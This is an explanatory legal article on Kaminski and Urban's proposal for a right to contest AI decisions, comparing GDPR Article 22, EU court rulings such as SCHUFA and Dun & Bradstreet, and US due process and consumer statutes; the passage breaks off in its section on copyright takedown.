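# Kaminski and Urban on the right to contest AI decisions under the GDPR and US law

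## The article and the terms of its comparison

A right to contest is a person's legal right to challenge a decision about them and have someone reconsider it. Familiar forms include appeals against court judgments and complaints to public agencies. Legislators and scholars now disagree about how far the right should extend to automated decisions, which software makes wholly or mainly without human judgment. Governments and companies use such software to distribute welfare benefits, hire and dismiss workers, remove posts from online platforms and decide who stays in prison.

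The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, contains an express right to contest certain automated decisions. In the US, constitutional due process requires government to give notice and a hearing before it takes a person's life, liberty or property. This duty covers only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government, so it does not require private lenders or employers to offer a hearing.

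In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban compare the GDPR with US law and ask what appeal, if any, a person should have against a decision by AI. Margot Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado. Jennifer Urban is a clinical professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, and has chaired the board of California's privacy agency. Urban had already studied one of the US schemes in the comparison, the procedure for removing infringing material from websites, with Karaganis and Schofield in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016).

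### The thesis

By 2021, US proposals for regulating AI had largely converged on systemic regulation, which sets rules for a whole AI system rather than for individual cases. The usual tools are audits and algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely harms, often before using it. These tools can miss individual mistakes. A lender's scoring software might pass an audit with a low overall error rate and still reject an applicant because their file includes the debts of someone with the same name.

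Kaminski and Urban argue "instead—or really, in addition—for an individual right to contest AI decisions". They would keep audits and impact assessments and add the individual right to them. They model the right on due process, adapt it to digital conditions, and extend it to decisions by private companies, which goes beyond what the Constitution requires. They argue that the US should adopt such a right, and that it would fit a long tradition of due process theory. The introduction is a little more guarded than the abstract. In it, they "find merit in the possibility" of such a right and turn to how to design one that works.

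The GDPR already combines the two approaches, pairing systemic measures with individual rights to notice, access, objection and contestation. Other bodies were adopting or recommending similar rights when the article appeared. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, had added a related right to its amended data protection convention, which forty countries had signed and twelve had ratified. Brazil's 2018 data protection law included a right to request review of automated decisions. Canada's privacy commissioner recommended a right to contest in November 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development included one in its recommendations on AI.

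Scholars had nonetheless written far more about the GDPR's so-called right to explanation than about its right to contest. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, quote Kaminski and Urban's view that contestation without an explanation is a "meaningless endeavor". But an explanation alone changes nothing for the person who receives it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestation from what computer scientists call recourse. A person contesting a decision thinks it is wrong, while a person seeking recourse accepts it as correct and wants to know what to change, such as which debt to pay off before applying again.

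### Reasons for a right to contest

The most practical reason for a right to contest is that it helps correct errors. People have information about their own cases that the software lacks, such as which debts are theirs, and a challenge lets them give that information to someone who can act on it. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that individual challenges can also uncover systemic errors and so help improve the system. This supports Kaminski and Urban's pairing of individual and systemic tools, although somebody has to collect the complaints and look for patterns in them. A bank that settles each complaint separately may never notice that forty of them have the same cause.

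Respect for the person is a different kind of reason to let people contest decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar list Kaminski and Urban among the scholars who think contestation is valuable in itself, whether or not it changes the result. On this view, an institution that makes an important decision about someone owes that person a chance to answer, and denying it wrongs them even when the decision is accurate.

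How much it is reasonable to spend on a right to contest depends partly on which of these reasons matters more. Metikoš and van Domselaar set out the economic approach of the legal scholar Richard Posner, under which a good procedure minimises the sum of error costs (the social cost of wrong decisions) and direct costs (the cost of running the procedure). Suppose, with invented figures, that each appeal costs a lender $50 to handle and that one appeal in a hundred corrects a mistake worth $2,000. The expected gain per appeal is $20, which is less than the $50 it costs, so on Posner's test the lender should not offer appeals. Someone who values contestation for its own sake would reply that the other ninety-nine applicants also received something they were due. Kaminski and Urban rely on both reasons, so such a calculation does not settle the matter for them, though it does bear on how elaborate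 the procedure should be.

The rest of the case concerns accountability and the rule of law. Kaminski and Urban start from the premise that the rule of law requires a way for people to dispute decisions that seriously affect them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises them as arguing that the right also protects substantive values, including fairness, justice and consistency. The same paper describes contestability as the mechanism for holding someone responsible when a decision falls short of the standards that apply to it. This matters most where a company would otherwise just blame its software for a bad result.

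### Difficulties the authors concede

Many AI systems are opaque. Kaminski and Urban expected machine decisions to become harder to scrutinise as machine learning spread, and later technical work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Engineers often study an opaque model from the outside. In LIME, a widely used method, they change the input slightly, observe how the output changes, and list the features that made the most difference. This approximates the model's behaviour near one case. Several plausible explanations of the same model can contradict one another, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

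A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change in the facts would have produced a different result, for example that the bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $3,000 more a year. A different postcode might also have led to approval, and that explanation would be much more useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) warns that, because the two sides in a dispute have opposed interests, decision-makers may choose the explanations that are least helpful for a challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* finds that common explanation methods offer quite limited insight into whether a decision is correct, even when people add their own intuitions. If that is right, a duty to explain cannot by itself make contestation meaningful.

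Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Kaminski and Urban note that it may also bias people against those who challenge that output. It can therefore distort both the original decision and the review. A loan officer who sees a low score may approve the refusal without reading the file, and a colleague who handles the complaint may start from the same score and treat the applicant's account as an excuse. A right to human review is worth less if the reviewer defers to the software, even if the reviewer has full formal authority.

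Automation saves money largely by removing people from the process, and a right to contest brings some of them back. Kaminski and Urban acknowledge, in a passage that Metikoš and van Domselaar quote, that the costs of making AI contestable "might make the use of AI unwieldy". But using AI in more cases increases the need for a check on errors as well as the savings. One careless official affects the people on one caseload, whereas a faulty system can make the same mistake about everyone it assesses. Metikoš and van Domselaar take this to be a reason for stronger contestation where courts use AI in large numbers of cases.

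Poor notice can defeat the right before any of these difficulties arise, because an applicant who never learns that software made the decision has no reason to challenge the software.

### Two axes and four archetypes

Kaminski and Urban sort possible schemes for a right to contest along two axes. One runs from contestation rules to contestation standards. In legal theory, a rule has precise content before anyone applies it, while an interpreter works out the content of a standard case by case. A contestation rule therefore specifies in advance what notice the person must receive, how long they have to complain, how long the other side has to respond, and what form the complaint must take. A contestation standard establishes the right, "leaving the procedural details to future decision-makers, private or public".

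When a bank refuses a loan based on a software score, a contestation rule might give the applicant 30 days to complain and the bank 45 days to reply. If the bank misses its deadline, it has broken the law, and the applicant can prove this from the dates alone. A contestation standard gives the applicant only a right to contest the refusal. The bank may then design the complaint form, choose the reviewer and set its own timetable. An applicant who has waited three months must persuade a regulator or a court that three months is too long.

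US law on online platforms contains both rules and standards. Michael Goodyear contrasts copyright law with trademark law. The copyright statute sets out a long list of requirements for platforms, while in trademark law a court decision about eBay requires platforms to do little more than remove infringing content once they have specific knowledge of it. The contrast concerns what platforms owe to rights holders, but it gives an idea of how much a standard can leave open.

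The research on explanations does not point clearly to either end of this axis. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* calls for a well-defined procedure to stop decision-makers from picking convenient explanations, which favours rules. But it also finds a uniform procedure unrealistic, because people differ in their grounds for complaint and their means of building a case, and it adds that tailoring the procedure to them raises costs. A rule could perhaps fix the deadlines and leave the content of the explanation more flexible.

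The other axis runs from procedural to substantive contestation. Procedural contestation gives a person a process for challenging a decision without tying the challenge to particular legal grounds, while substantive contestation also specifies grounds on which the challenge can succeed. In the loan case, a purely procedural scheme might require the bank to receive the complaint, have an employee consider it and send an answer, even if the answer only confirms the refusal. A substantive scheme might also bar the bank from relying on inaccurate data. If the applicant then shows that the bank recorded a monthly income of $2,400 instead of $4,200, the bank has to reassess the application with the right figure.

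Legal grounds do not help much without the evidence to establish them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that challengers face two gates, access to evidence and substantive liability rules. A person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the score or test what a different input would have produced. The first gate can arise on either side of Kaminski and Urban's second axis, since a scheme of either type can leave the evidence with the decision-maker.

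Combining the two axes gives four archetypes, which the table applies to the refused loan.

| Archetype | What the law specifies | What the applicant can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural contestation rule | Notice, deadlines and steps | A reply within 45 days, with no set grounds for reversal |
| Substantive contestation rule | Notice, deadlines, steps and grounds | A reply within 45 days, and a new assessment if the income figure was wrong |
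| Procedural contestation standard | A general right to contest | Some form of reconsideration, on terms that others settle later |
| Substantive contestation standard | A general right to contest, with grounds | A new assessment if the income figure was wrong, with the procedure left open |

The archetypes mark the ends of each axis, and an actual law can fall between them. For instance, it might set a deadline for the reply but let the company choose the form of review.

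Kaminski and Urban then examine four existing schemes to show the archetypes in practice. The two European schemes are the GDPR's right to contest, including member states' versions of it, and the right to be forgotten, under which a person can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. The two American schemes are the Fair Credit Billing Act's procedure for disputed credit card charges and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's notice-and-takedown procedure. Kaminski and Urban chose these schemes because they wanted models for what they call "privatized process at speed and at scale", and card issuers, websites and search engines all handle such challenges in the first instance. Only the GDPR right is specifically about automated decisions. The other three can show how companies deal with large numbers of complaints, but a disputed charge or an infringing file does not require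 anyone to explain a statistical prediction.

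## What Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person and what it leaves open

### The bar and its exceptions

Article 22 begins with a bar on automated decisions, and the right to contest appears only in its third paragraph. The first paragraph gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a welfare payment, for example, has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant decisions include automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

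European regulators read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. Svetlichnaya (2025) reports in *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions* that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection regulators, holds that the prohibition applies whether or not the person takes any action. If people had to invoke the right first, a bank could automate all its refusals and make exceptions only for the few applicants who objected.

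Article 22's bar applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the Board's guidelines, a company cannot avoid it by adding an employee who only approves what the software produces. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the result. But if a loan officer actually weighs a score against the rest of the file, the decision falls outside Article 22, so the applicant cannot contest it under that article.

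Article 22's bar on automating significant decisions has three exceptions. A controller (the company or public body that decides why and how to use personal data) may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An online lender might rely on the contract exception and a tax authority on an authorising law. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the controller needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

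The required safeguards depend on which exception applies. If a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22 requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down "suitable measures", which the article does not list. A parliament that lets a benefits agency automate its decisions must therefore protect claimants, but the article does not expressly require it to let them contest those decisions. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, includes a right to challenge among the safeguards for all permitted automated decisions. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

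The right to contest in Article 22 applies to automated decisions that the article permits. If none of its exceptions applies, the person has a different complaint, that the controller should not have left the decision to software.

### Human intervention and contestation

Human intervention means that a human with real authority reviews an automated decision. Contestation differs in what the reviewer has to consider. In the earlier example of the bank that recorded an applicant's income wrongly, if the applicant asks only for human intervention, an employee might open the file, see the low figure and confirm the refusal. If the applicant contests the decision by saying that the figure is wrong, the bank has to deal with that claim.

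The text does not settle whether a person must use the three safeguards together. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that if the rights are separate, a person could contest a decision without asking for human intervention. The bank could then correct the income figure, rerun the same software and issue a new decision without involving a human. The safeguards would also apply to that decision, so the applicant could contest it. If the rights must be used together, a human has to take part from the first challenge.

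In 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on data protection, commented on a proposed consumer credit law. According to Svetlichnaya, it wanted reviewers to have appropriate authority and the capability to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. It gave no criteria for authority or capability. A bank could perhaps meet these requirements on paper by giving a junior employee the power to reverse refusals, while judging them by how few they reverse.

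### A right without a procedure

Kaminski and Urban consider the right to contest clearly established in the GDPR but also "barely articulated", a phrase quoted in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Article 22 requires certain controllers to let people contest decisions, but it does not say how long a person has to complain, what form the complaint must take, which grounds can succeed or who must review it. It also does not say whether the original decision stays in force in the meantime, which matters a great deal to someone who has lost a job or a benefit.

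Article 12 of the GDPR sets a general deadline of one month for a controller to tell a person what action it has taken on a request under Articles 15 to 22. The controller can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. The deadline does not determine how thorough the controller's review must be.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) draw on Kaminski and Urban to describe the right to contest as a standard without specific procedural rules. They add that the regulators' guidelines do not fill in its content either. Kaminski made a similar point about the bare text at a 2022 hearing (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting*, 2022). Of the archetypes, Article 22 comes closest to a procedural contestation standard.

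Some scholars think Article 22 requires more than its brief text states. In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Bayamlıoğlu (2022) treats contestation as the article's core remedy and argues that it implies transparency requirements. On this reading, a controller must build a way to challenge decisions into its process and respond adequately to each challenge. This is a reasonable inference from the purpose of the right, but the article does not spell out these duties. A controller can therefore dispute them, and the person then needs a regulator or a court to settle the matter.

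Later EU legislation has done little to supply a procedure for contesting decisions. The Commission's proposal for a new consumer credit directive included an express right to contest automated credit assessments. As Svetlichnaya recounts, the final directive of 2023 replaced this with a right to "request a review" by the creditor, although it also requires creditors to tell consumers about human review and the procedure for contesting. The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems but does not mention a right to contest.

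### National laws

The authorising-law exception lets national parliaments write their own safeguards. The UK, then still a member state, did so in section 14 of its *Data Protection Act 2018*, which set out a fairly detailed procedure. The section covered significant automated decisions that the law required or authorised, but not those based on contract or consent.

Under section 14, in Part 2 of the Act (*General processing*), the controller had to notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that software alone had made the decision. The person then had one month from receipt to ask the controller to reconsider the decision or make a new one that was not solely automated. The controller had to consider the request, including any relevant information the person supplied, and report the outcome in writing within the GDPR's usual time limit. These requirements came close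 to a right to contest the decision, whereas a person refused a private loan had only the general wording of Article 22.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, whose text appears in the UK edition of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new articles remove the general bar on solely automated decisions but keep restrictions on those that use sensitive data or rely on a legal basis for processing that the Act introduced. A controller may make any other significant decision by automation alone if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision.

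This extends the right to contest in one respect, because the same safeguards now apply whether a decision rests on contract, consent, an authorising law or some other basis. But the new articles omit section 14's duty to send written notice and its one-month period for a request. They allow a minister to specify by regulation how and when controllers must provide the safeguards and what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use these powers to write a detailed rule, but until then the UK has a broader standard in place of section 14's narrow rule.

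The new articles were not yet fully in force in late January 2026. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that the reform's data protection provisions have since come into force. In March 2026 the ICO updated its draft guidance to match and added a section on the safeguards (ICO, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026).

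As State and colleagues note, France and Hungary wrote an express right to an explanation into national law. The French provision, now Article 47 of the country's data protection act, lets public bodies make individual administrative decisions by algorithm alone under certain conditions. The public body must disclose in the decision that an algorithm produced it, and must understand the system well enough to explain, in detail and in plain terms, how it handled the person's case. Public bodies may not decide administrative appeals by software alone, so French law guarantees human involvement at the appeal stage, which the wording of Article 22 leaves uncertain. This guarantee covers only public decisions, so someone refused by a French bank still depends mainly on the GDPR.

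### The link to explanation

Most of the GDPR's rules on the information a person needs to challenge a decision are outside Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people that they use automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and requires it to give the information at that time. Article 14 applies when the data come from someone else, such as a credit agency, and normally allows up to a month. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later.

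Recital 71 goes further and mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Because these words appear in the preamble and not in Article 22, scholars disputed for years whether the right existed. Sceptics argued that the GDPR gave people a right only to general information about how a system works. A bank could provide this before anyone applied for a loan, for example by telling all customers that its software uses income and existing debts. An explanation of a particular refusal would have to include how the software assessed that applicant's income and debts.

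Wachter and colleagues accepted that the reasons for a decision could help someone contest it, but they found no explicit link in the GDPR between explanation and contestation. The opposing argument is that if a person has a right to contest a decision, the controller must reveal enough about it for the person to challenge it on substance. Bayamlıoğlu takes this approach and asks how far the information guaranteed by Articles 13 to 15 can support a challenge, given technical complexity and companies' interest in keeping their methods secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law is final, has since largely accepted that explanation and contestation are linked.

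### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court's first major ruling on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it a negative score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

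If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, OQ faced a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA owed her none of the duties that come with an automated decision, and the lender, which did make the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court closed this gap. It held that the automated production of a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between a scorer and a lender. It also confirmed that the article contains a prohibition that applies even if the person takes no action. It left the German court to examine whether Germany's law on scoring authorises such decisions and provides adequate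 safeguards.

The ruling brings many more companies within reach of Article 22, since firms also buy scores about tenants, job applicants and possible fraudsters. It applies only when the company using a score "draws strongly" on it. A lender that nearly always refuses people with low scores plainly meets this test, but one that treats the score as one factor among ten may not, and applicants usually cannot tell which kind of lender they are dealing with. The ruling also leaves open how an applicant can get a new decision, since persuading a credit agency to correct a score does not oblige the lender to reopen the loan application.

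### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explanation as a means to contest

In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked the company for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide it, and an Austrian court found that the company had not done enough. When CK tried to enforce that finding, the city of Vienna refused to act, saying the company had already complied. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

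The Court answered in February 2025 that Article 15 entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. It tied this right to Article 22, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly express their view on it or contest it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation would suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

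Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the allegedly protected information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The person may still have to go through a separate proceeding before learning anything useful.

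*Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* welcomes the requirement to give an understandable explanation but argues that the ruling weakens people's ability to assess these systems independently, because it excludes detailed technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. How much this matters depends on why the person is challenging the decision. If CK's file contained someone else's debts, a plain account of the data and their effect would probably show her the mistake. If she suspected that the model penalised her neighbourhood, she or an expert acting for her would need to test the model, which a short explanation would not allow.

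There is also some evidence that current explanations would not easily meet the Court's standard. State and colleagues showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision, including some that compared the applicant with similar people who had received a different result. They collected nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The sample is very small, but loan applicants without legal training are unlikely to find the explanations easier to understand.

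### Enforcement and the proposed rewrite

A person who believes a controller has breached Article 22 can complain to a national regulator or go to court, where they can seek compensation. Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. A human rights organisation had taken complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL, and the case passed to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low.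 The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* explains that Article 22 applied because no human took part in the decisions and a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, noting that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, *Exclusive Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* (2026). The size of the fine gives other companies a strong reason to check whether they may automate such decisions at all. They can learn much less from it about how to handle a challenge, because the regulator's findings concern the prohibition and the duty to inform drivers. The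 drivers waited years for the outcome, and a fine goes to the state. A Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

The prohibition may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that controllers may make them only on the existing grounds of contract, authorising law or explicit consent. It would also say that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Regulators interpret necessity narrowly under the current text, so a lender that could reasonably use loan officers may find it hard to rely on the contract exception.

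The Commission's proposal would keep the safeguards in the third paragraph but make more automated decisions lawful. Where people can now object to the automation itself, they would have to rely on the right to contest the result, which is the least developed part of the article. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text.

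### The right to be forgotten

Kaminski and Urban's other European example, the right to be forgotten, gives people clearer grounds for a challenge. The Court of Justice recognised it in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment. People can ask a search company to remove results that appear in a search for their name, on grounds including that the information is inadequate, no longer relevant or excessive. The company makes the first decision, and a person who disagrees can turn to a regulator or a court. The company has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the information, which is greater if the person plays a role in public life. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe*, explain that privacy and freedom of expression have equal weight in principle, so the result depends on the circumstances,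 and they expect the balancing to remain difficult. An old report of an unpaid debt might deserve removal if it concerns a retired shopkeeper, but not if it concerns a candidate for finance minister. The right is close to a substantive contestation standard, with a private company working out the procedure and applying the test to each case.

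## What US law offers a person who wants to challenge a decision

US law has no general counterpart to Article 22. If a government body made an automated decision, a person can challenge it under the Constitution. Otherwise, they need a statute that covers the transaction, and these statutes differ a good deal in what they provide.

### Hearings against the government

The Supreme Court set a high standard for government in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing, as the lecture slides *contestability and law* recount, and Kelly and others sued. The city offered a full hearing only after payments had ended, which the Court held was too late for people who might have nothing else to live on. Before cutting off aid, the city had to tell recipients why, let them present evidence in person and question witnesses against them,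 and have an impartial official decide the case and give reasons.

The Court also required hearings to suit the capacities and circumstances of the people who use them. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau and colleagues apply this requirement to software. They want agencies to tell people when an automated system played a part in their case, with enough detail for them to understand the decision and know what they must present to contest it. They also want agencies to keep records of each version of a system, so that the agencies can reproduce a decision from the same inputs when someone later challenges it.

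The Court was less generous in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed medical reports and a questionnaire he had filled in. He could have a hearing afterwards but wanted one first. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
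- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguards

Eldridge lost under this test. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a delay to cause less hardship than in Kelly's case. It also thought that written medical evidence would usually settle the question, which made a prior hearing less valuable. Courts still use the three factors, so the amount of process a person can demand varies by programme.

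US agencies traditionally make general rules after public consultation and decide individual cases after notice and a hearing. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008), well before Kaminski and Urban proposed their right to contest, that automation had upset this system. Software can do both jobs at once without the safeguards of either. A programmer who misstates an eligibility rule in code has in effect changed the rule without consultation, and the software then applies the changed rule to each claimant. A hearing may not catch the mistake, because the claimant has not received meaningful notice and the hearing officer tends to assume that the computer is right.

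Citron also thought the *Mathews* test poorly suited to automated systems, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost while the benefit of correcting it is spread over many cases. Suppose an expert would charge $300,000 to find a fault in a state's benefits software, and the fault has cost one claimant $2,000. The expense looks absurd for a single case, but if 1,000 people have each lost that much, their losses total $2 million. Under *Mathews*, courts should consider the general run of cases, so a judge could count the other 999. But someone would have to show that those cases exist, and a claimant rarely has that evidence at the start of a case.

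Later experience bears out much of Citron's concern. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes benefits systems that programmers had given the wrong rules, more often through mistake or inattention than by design. Some of these systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation, in violation of due process. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, of US states that failed to tell people about a decision, explain it adequately or say how to appeal, even though the constitutional right to due process applied.

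### A secret score in Houston

A federal trial court applied due process to an algorithm in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers partly on their students' test results, using software from SAS, and could end the employment of teachers with low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. The district neither calculated nor checked the scores, and teachers who suspected a mistake could not recalculate their own. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

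The district asked the court to reject the teachers' claims without a trial. The judge let the due process claim proceed because teachers without access to the data and method had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop firing teachers based on the scores. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice left such secrecy claims for a regulator or court to weigh.

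The parties settled before trial, so the ruling is only a preliminary one by a single trial court, and other courts do not have to follow it. In the settlement, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers under contract while the scores remained unverifiable. The judge had rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. Due process let the teachers challenge the secrecy of the procedure, but it gave them little help against a bad measure that a public body applies openly.

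Even when challenging a government decision, a person must first show that it affects their life, liberty or property. The Houston teachers could point to their contracts. But in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university teacher whose one-year appointment had run out had no property interest in another year, and so no constitutional right to a hearing. A job applicant rejected by a public employer's software would probably face the same problem.

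### Private decisions and due process theory

The Fourteenth Amendment requires the states to provide due process, and the Fifth Amendment requires the same of the federal government. Neither covers ordinary private conduct. A private company counts as a state actor only in limited circumstances, such as when it performs a function that traditionally only government performed, or when government compelled the challenged conduct.

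Regulation and market power are not enough to make a company a state actor. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company cut off a customer who said she had received no notice or hearing. The Supreme Court found no state action, even though the state licensed and closely regulated the company, which had a partial monopoly in its area. If an electricity supplier like that owes no constitutional hearing, a bank that refuses a loan or a platform that removes a video very probably owes none either. But a public body remains bound by the Constitution when it buys software from a private firm, as the Houston case shows.

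Kaminski and Urban nonetheless see a right against private companies as consistent with due process theory, which concerns why people should get a hearing, while doctrine determines which institutions must provide one. Several of the reasons for a hearing do not depend on who made the decision. A false debt on an applicant's file leads to a mistaken refusal whether the lender is public or private, and the applicant is equally well placed to point it out. This answers the objection that a right against companies would be foreign to American thinking about process. It does not show that every company should hold hearings, because a rejected customer, unlike a welfare recipient, can sometimes go elsewhere. Legislators can also create a right against companies by statute without amending the Constitution, and Congress had done so for credit card bills by 1974.

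### Disputing a credit card charge

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 comes close to a substantive contestation rule, because it specifies the procedure and the kinds of error a cardholder can dispute. These errors include charges the cardholder did not make, wrong amounts, missing credits, arithmetic mistakes and goods that never arrived. A cardholder can even dispute a charge just to get clarification and documents.

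Suppose a bank sends a statement on 1 March with a $300 charge for a jacket that was never delivered. Under the Act's text, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, the cardholder's written complaint must reach the bank within 60 days, by 30 April. The complaint must identify the account and the amount, and give the cardholder's reasons for thinking the charge is wrong. If it arrives on 10 April, the bank must acknowledge it within 30 days, by 10 May, unless the bank resolves the matter sooner. Within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days after the complaint arrives (9 July), the bank must correct the account or explain in writing why the charge stands.

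Until it has done this, the bank may not try to collect the $300, or close or restrict the account because the cardholder has not paid it. It may still show the charge on statements if it says that payment is not required for now, and count the amount against the credit limit. The bank must investigate before rejecting the complaint and supply copies of its evidence on request. Because the complaint is about undelivered goods, the bank also cannot treat the charge as correct unless it determines that the jacket was delivered or sent, and tells the cardholder so.

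A bank that breaks these rules forfeits the disputed amount and any finance charges on it, up to $50. In the jacket case, it could still collect the other $250 if the charge was correct. The $50 cap was low even in 1974, and inflation has since greatly reduced its value. Cardholders can also sue for damages, and Law360's *Unpacking the Increasingly Popular Fair Credit Billing Act* (2024) describes growing use of the Act, often by people without lawyers or in arbitration. It attributes the appeal of these claims to the Act's focus on the procedure a creditor follows, and a missed deadline is much easier to prove than an unreasonable investigation.

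The procedure favours cardholders mainly because they keep their money while the bank investigates, which gives the bank a reason to finish quickly and makes waiting easier for the cardholder. Merchants are in a weaker position because the Act regulates what the bank owes the cardholder and leaves the merchant's rights and obligations largely to contract. Morriss and Korosec, in *Private Dispute Resolution in the Card Context*, describe how card networks keep these disputes cheap by using rigid deadlines, payments for producing information, and the most junior staff who can handle each step. The networks' systems show that private companies can process very large numbers of challenges when the questions are narrow.

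The same protection would be harder to give someone refused a loan, because suspending the refusal would mean lending the money. Suspending a $300 charge leaves the cardholder where they were before the dispute. The protection would transfer more easily to decisions that take away something a person already has. For instance, a platform could keep a driver's account open while it reviews an automated decision to close it, unless there was a safety risk.

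### Copyright takedown

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields websites from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing material when a copyright owner complains. Suppose a film critic posts a video review that includes a 20-second clip. The studio sends the platform a notice that identifies the film and the video, and states in good faith that the use is unauthorised. The platform takes the video down and tells the critic.

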